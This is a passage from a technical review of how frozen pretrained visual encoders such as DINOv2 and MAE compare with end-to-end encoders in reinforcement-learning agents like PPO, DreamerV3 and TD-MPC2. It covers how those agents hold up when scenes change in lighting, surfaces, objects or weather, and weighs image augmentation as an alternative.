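Under the full change, DINOv2 more than doubled PPO's success rate, from 0.29 to 0.66, and raised TD-MPC2's from 0.54 to 0.80. With the masked autoencoder, PPO's success rate was 0.26, slightly below the end-to-end agent's. Using a frozen encoder trained on a large collection of photographs therefore does not guarantee robustness.

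Both the drop in score and the final score matter. DreamerV3 lost only 14 points, compared with 26 for PPO on DINOv2, but ended with a lower score. Five of its 25 runs had not learned to find the goal reliably even in the training house.

The gains from DINOv2 are much larger than the variation between seeds. They held up when Srivastava and colleagues corrected for making 28 comparisons between agents, but the gain from augmentation did not. DINOv2 helped TD-MPC2 in all five houses and PPO in four. In the fifth, which was the smallest, end-to-end PPO already succeeded 79% of the time after the full change.

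However, the agents differ in more than their encoders. End-to-end PPO trained 4.8 million weights, while PPO on DINOv2 trained only 0.21 million. TD-MPC2 received three small frames when it learned its own encoder and the code of a single, larger frame when it used DINOv2. Only two pairs of agents differ in just one respect: PPO with and without augmentation, and PPO on I-JEPA and on MAE. The study therefore provides good evidence that agents perform better with DINOv2 in these houses, but it can't separate the benefit of freezing an encoder from the benefit of the photographs DINOv2 was trained on.

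### A new bed and a new wall

The single changes had very different effects. This table leaves out clutter, which hardly affected any agent, and the runs that failed to learn the training house. The results for replacing the goal object come from the four houses where the simulator had a suitable substitute.

| Agent | No change | Lighting | Sky | Other objects | Goal object | Surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
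| PPO, end-to-end | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| PPO with augmentation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO on frozen I-JEPA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| PPO on frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| PPO on frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
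| TD-MPC2 on frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Replacing only the goal object cut end-to-end PPO's success from 0.94 to 0.58, although it shifted the distribution of pixel values by only about one of 256 brightness levels. New lighting shifted the distribution by about five levels but had almost no effect on PPO's success. The size of this shift is therefore a poor guide to how much a change in the scene will reduce success.

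The occasional slight difference in the new object's shape doesn't explain the drop, because TD-MPC2 stayed at 0.99 even in the house where the swap changed the path to the goal most, by up to 49 cm. PPO fell from 0.94 to 0.33 in the same house. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that end-to-end PPO had learned to recognise one particular object. This fits Higgins and colleagues' argument for DARLA that reward ties an encoder to details of the training scene.

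The frozen encoders may also have done better here because the goal never moved, so an agent could succeed by remembering the way to it. The three PPO agents with frozen encoders received the average of all the patch codes, to which a distant bed contributes little and the walls and floor contribute most. They may have navigated largely by the walls. This would explain why the agent on MAE still succeeded in 87% of episodes with a new goal object but in only 47% with new surfaces. An agent's success after the goal object is swapped therefore doesn't prove that it can recognise an unfamiliar bed.

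New surfaces lowered success the most on average, from 0.94 to 0.66 across the eight agent types. This may be partly because the agents used the walls to tell where they were. Each house had only one new set of surfaces, so the study can't separate the effect of the materials from the effect of the house.

The effects of the separate changes on success do not add up to the effect of the combined change. For end-to-end PPO, the separate drops sum to 0.94, but the combined change lowered success by 0.64. For TD-MPC2, the separate drops sum to 0.34, but the combined change lowered success by 0.45. A designer who tests only one factor at a time could therefore underestimate the combined drop, even for a fairly robust agent.

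### Where encoders learned from scratch did better

Schneider, Krug and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on up to ten tasks, including walking, stacking cubes and collecting objects in a 3D world. Each agent either learned its usual encoder from scratch or used a frozen pre-trained encoder followed by one trainable linear layer. The frozen encoders included CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, as well as DINOv2, R3M and VC-1.

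Agents trained on 80% of the possible scene variations, such as different colours and sizes of objects, and were then tested on the remaining 20%. On average, the encoders learned from scratch scored best in these held-out scenes, and their advantage was clearest in the DeepMind Control Suite. VC-1 was the only frozen encoder that did well in different kinds of task.

Schneider and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images from the tasks themselves and then froze them. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the two-stage design with equal image data. The autoencoders were trained on the same range of scenes as the encoders learned from scratch, but the two-stage agents did worse in the held-out scenes.

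Reconstruction alone can't explain why the frozen autoencoders did worse, because DreamerV3's own encoder also learns by rebuilding images. But DreamerV3 trains its encoder to predict rewards too, and keeps training it as the policy improves. Schneider and colleagues suggest that encoders trained without rewards may lack information a world model needs to predict them. In a pendulum task, agents whose world models predicted rewards badly tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.66 between error and score). The correlation was much weaker for errors in predicting the next code (−0.22). Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single simple task, and the frozen autoencoders also had a different network design from DreamerV3's usual encoder.

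### Changes of a kind absent from training

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that those tests were too mild. They call a shift "hard" if it changes something that stayed constant during training. A new cube colour is an easy shift for an agent that trained with many colours, but a hard one for an agent that trained only with red cubes.

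Each DreamerV3 agent had either an encoder learned from scratch or a pretrained DINOv2 or CLIP encoder. The pretrained encoders were frozen, fine-tuned in the last quarter of their layers, or fine-tuned completely. In the first task, a robot arm picked up household objects from a table. With unfamiliar objects in new positions, the agent that had learned its encoder from scratch did best, as in the 2024 study. When the table also had a darker wood texture that no agent had seen in training, this agent did worse than one acting at random and tended to turn its camera away from the table. The agent with a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 lost 28% of its return.

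The second task was driving on a simulated motorway. The agents trained in bright, mostly clear weather, and every test used very different conditions. The agent that learned from scratch lost 79% of its return in the milder test conditions and 87% in the darkest and foggiest. The agent that used a frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%.

Complete fine-tuning worked well in familiar scenes but failed on the new table and in the worst weather. This supports the concern of Marangola and colleagues about encoders that keep learning in a simulator. Partial fine-tuning did better. Across the two pretrained encoders and two tasks that Jones and colleagues tested, it had the highest average return under the hardest shift in three of the four cases. The exception was DINOv2 in the driving task, where freezing the encoder was best.

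They also tested how well the fine-tuned encoders could still classify ordinary photographs. Agents coped better with hard shifts when their encoders had kept more of this ability, with correlations of 0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the robot arm. Higher return in familiar scenes did not go with higher return under the hardest shift (correlations of −0.22 and −0.50). These figures are rough because there were so few encoders. The study is also limited because it used only three seeds per agent and compared the pretrained encoders with DreamerV3's standard encoder instead of one trained with image augmentation.

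### Why the studies disagree

Srivastava and colleagues list three differences that could explain why DINOv2 helped in their houses but not in the 2024 study. They did not test these explanations, but the other two studies contain some relevant evidence.

The most convincing explanation is that the same kind of change occurred during training in the 2024 study. An encoder that learns from scratch with many colours gets direct evidence that colour doesn't matter, so it needs photographs less. The robot-arm results of Jones and colleagues support this explanation, because the same agents swapped rank when the test moved from an easy shift to a hard one. But their easy shift changed objects and positions, while the hard one also changed a texture. A cleaner test would train one group of agents with many table textures and another with a single texture, then test both on the same new table.

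*The simulated scenes looked different.* DINOv2 was trained on photographs, which look more like a simulated house than a stick figure on a chequered floor. This may help explain why frozen encoders did so badly in the Control Suite. It can't explain the reversal on the robot arm, because the scenes in both tests came from the same simulator.

The use of only one linear layer after the frozen encoder seems a weak explanation for the 2024 study's results. Schneider and colleagues tried several layers and found almost no difference, although they tested this only with DreamerV3 and one pretrained encoder, VC-1. Jones and colleagues also passed the encoder's output through a single linear layer, and their frozen encoders still transferred well.

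Two other differences may matter. The 2024 agents trained for 3 to 5 million steps, compared with 300,000 in the houses. In the 2024 study, DreamerV3 also received a bonus for exploring, which probably gave an encoder learning from scratch more varied images. Neither study shows how much this contributed.

*VIGOR* (2026) argues that a world model needs more than a robust encoder, because the network that predicts future codes must also give consistent predictions when the scene changes. If new wallpaper shifts the code slightly, each predicted step could increase the error. In the houses, though, TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 did better than PPO on the same codes. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and starts again from a new image after every action, which may keep such errors small.

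### Image augmentation as a rival

Augmentation tries to provide the missing variety without a separate first stage. During training, the designer alters each image in a way that shouldn't affect the right action. For example, *random overlay* mixes the image o with an unrelated photograph x:

o′ = (1 − α)·o + α·x

The agent then has to act well on both o and o′. Since the photograph changes each time and the task stays the same, training on reward pushes the encoder to ignore the photograph. *Colour jitter* randomly changes the colours for the same purpose.

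Hansen and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch in this way with three frozen encoders: R3M, the masked autoencoder MVP, and PVR, a contrastive encoder trained on ImageNet. The policies learned four Control Suite tasks by imitation, with augmentation as the only visual variation, and then acted in changed scenes. The table gives average normalised scores.

| Test scene | From scratch, colour jitter | From scratch, random overlay | Best frozen encoder |
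|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 53.1 | 39.3 | 37.2 |
| Video background | 33.0 | 46.6 | 9.2 |

Both augmentations beat the best frozen encoder in both tests. Colour jitter helped most with new colours and overlay with video backgrounds, the changes they most resemble. Hansen and colleagues ran similar tests with reinforcement learning and concluded that augmentation is a strong alternative there too. They suspect that these visually simple tasks favour learning from scratch, and expect pretrained encoders to do better in more complicated scenes.

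Some of a pretrained encoder's robustness can come from augmentation. Of PVR, MVP and R3M, only PVR was trained with colour jitter, and it alone was clearly more robust than a network trained from scratch with small shifts as the only augmentation. Adding colour jitter later, while training the policy on a frozen encoder, did little to improve robustness. A frozen encoder's response to colour can't change, so the policy has to learn to tolerate the altered outputs.

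In the house study, colour-jitter augmentation raised PPO's success from 0.75 to 0.87 under a new sky and from 0.58 to 0.78 with a new goal object. It made no difference with new surfaces, where PPO scored 0.59 with and without it, probably because jitter changes the colours of the whole image together, while new wallpaper changes the pattern on one surface.

Longer training also reduced the benefit. After 150,000 steps, the augmented agent succeeded in 47% of episodes with new surfaces, lighting, sky and objects, compared with 27% for plain PPO. After 300,000 steps, the figures were 35% and 29%. Over the same period, the augmented agent's success in the training house rose from 84% to 93%. Xing and colleagues saw a similar decline in CarRacing. Comparing agents at a single point in training can therefore mislead.

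One response is to combine several augmentations. Wang and colleagues randomly apply either an overlay or a random filter, because an agent trained with only one tends to cope only with similar changes. Together with their losses for separating content from style, this gave the best generalisation they found on changed versions of Control Suite and robot-arm tasks. Their encoder learns alongside the policy, so the result is evidence that a well-designed end-to-end agent can also transfer to unfamiliar scenes without a separate first stage.

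### Which frozen encoders resist visual change

DINOv2 and MAE performed so differently in the houses that the choice of encoder matters as much as the decision to freeze it. Burns, Witzel and colleagues examined this choice in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*. They froze 15 encoders, used imitation learning to train policies on them for ten simulated robot-arm tasks, and then changed the lighting or textures or added distracting objects.

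Encoders designed for robots did well in the training scenes but lost their advantage in changed ones, where the best of them came seventh out of 15. The success rate with one version of MVP fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. An encoder trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on ordinary ImageNet photographs did better in changed scenes than all three robot encoders in the main comparison, although it had fewer training images. Training on images more relevant to robots is evidently not enough to make an encoder work well in changed scenes.

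Burns and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how well a vision transformer's attention picked out objects, the property that best predicted its robustness. The index divides the area where two regions overlap by the total area they cover. If an encoder attends to 60 patches, an object fills 40 and the two share 30, the index is 30/70, or 0.43. A high index is plausibly a sign of robustness because a policy that can separate an object from its background is less likely to depend on the background's appearance. Jones and colleagues also found a clear correlation with return under hard shifts (about 0.8), whereas Dong and colleagues found mixed results.

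Burns and colleagues tested two encoders on a real robot by having it pick up a screwdriver in a new position under different lighting. The policy using a contrastive encoder with a high Jaccard index succeeded in four of ten attempts, while the policy using MVP succeeded in none. This agrees with the simulation results, but ten attempts are weak evidence. The study didn't include an end-to-end agent, so it can help in choosing a frozen encoder but can't show whether using one is better than training end to end.

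The best choice of encoder may also depend on how the scene is expected to change. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), each robot policy learned to predict how one of six encoders would encode a future image. Policies trained with an autoencoder succeeded least often in changed scenes, at 60.0%. DINOv2 gave the best results with sensor noise and rearranged objects, while the vision encoder of Qwen, a vision-language model, was best with new lighting and backgrounds. These results fit with autoencoders' poor performance elsewhere, but they are only indirect evidence about two-stage agents, because the policies learned from demonstrations and predicted the encodings rather than taking them as input.

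### How the shift, the encoder and the learner affect the result

Whether a frozen encoder helps seems to depend most on whether the test scenes change a factor that stayed constant in training. If the designer can vary the factor during training, an encoder learned from scratch is a strong choice, and it performed better in most of the comparisons where test scenes contained new values of familiar factors. If the factor stays constant in training, such an encoder can fail completely. Designers can often imitate the changes they expect with augmentation, so a good pretrained encoder is more useful for changes they did not anticipate.

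Freezing helps only if the encoder already responds correctly to those changes. DINOv2 has the best record here, but PPO with DINOv2 still had a success rate of only 0.72 when the surfaces changed. Masked autoencoders are less predictable. VC-1 was among the better frozen encoders in the 2024 study, while MAE did worst in the houses. If the frozen encoder is not good enough in familiar scenes, fine-tuning only its last layers looks safer than fine-tuning the whole encoder.

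The learning algorithm also matters. In the fully changed houses, replacing PPO with TD-MPC2 added 25 points when both learned their own encoders and 14 when both used DINOv2. Replacing the learned encoder with DINOv2 added 37 points for PPO and 26 for TD-MPC2. Comparing a frozen encoder under a strong algorithm with an end-to-end agent under a weak one will therefore exaggerate the encoder's value.

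These results are much better evidence for DINOv2 than for two-stage training. The 2024 autoencoders had no extra image data, but they were never tested on a hard shift. The other two studies did test hard shifts, using encoders pretrained on millions of extra photographs. To isolate the effect of two-stage training, an experiment would have to train the first-stage encoder on the same images the end-to-end agent receives, use the same augmentation for both, and then test both agents after changing something that had stayed constant throughout training.
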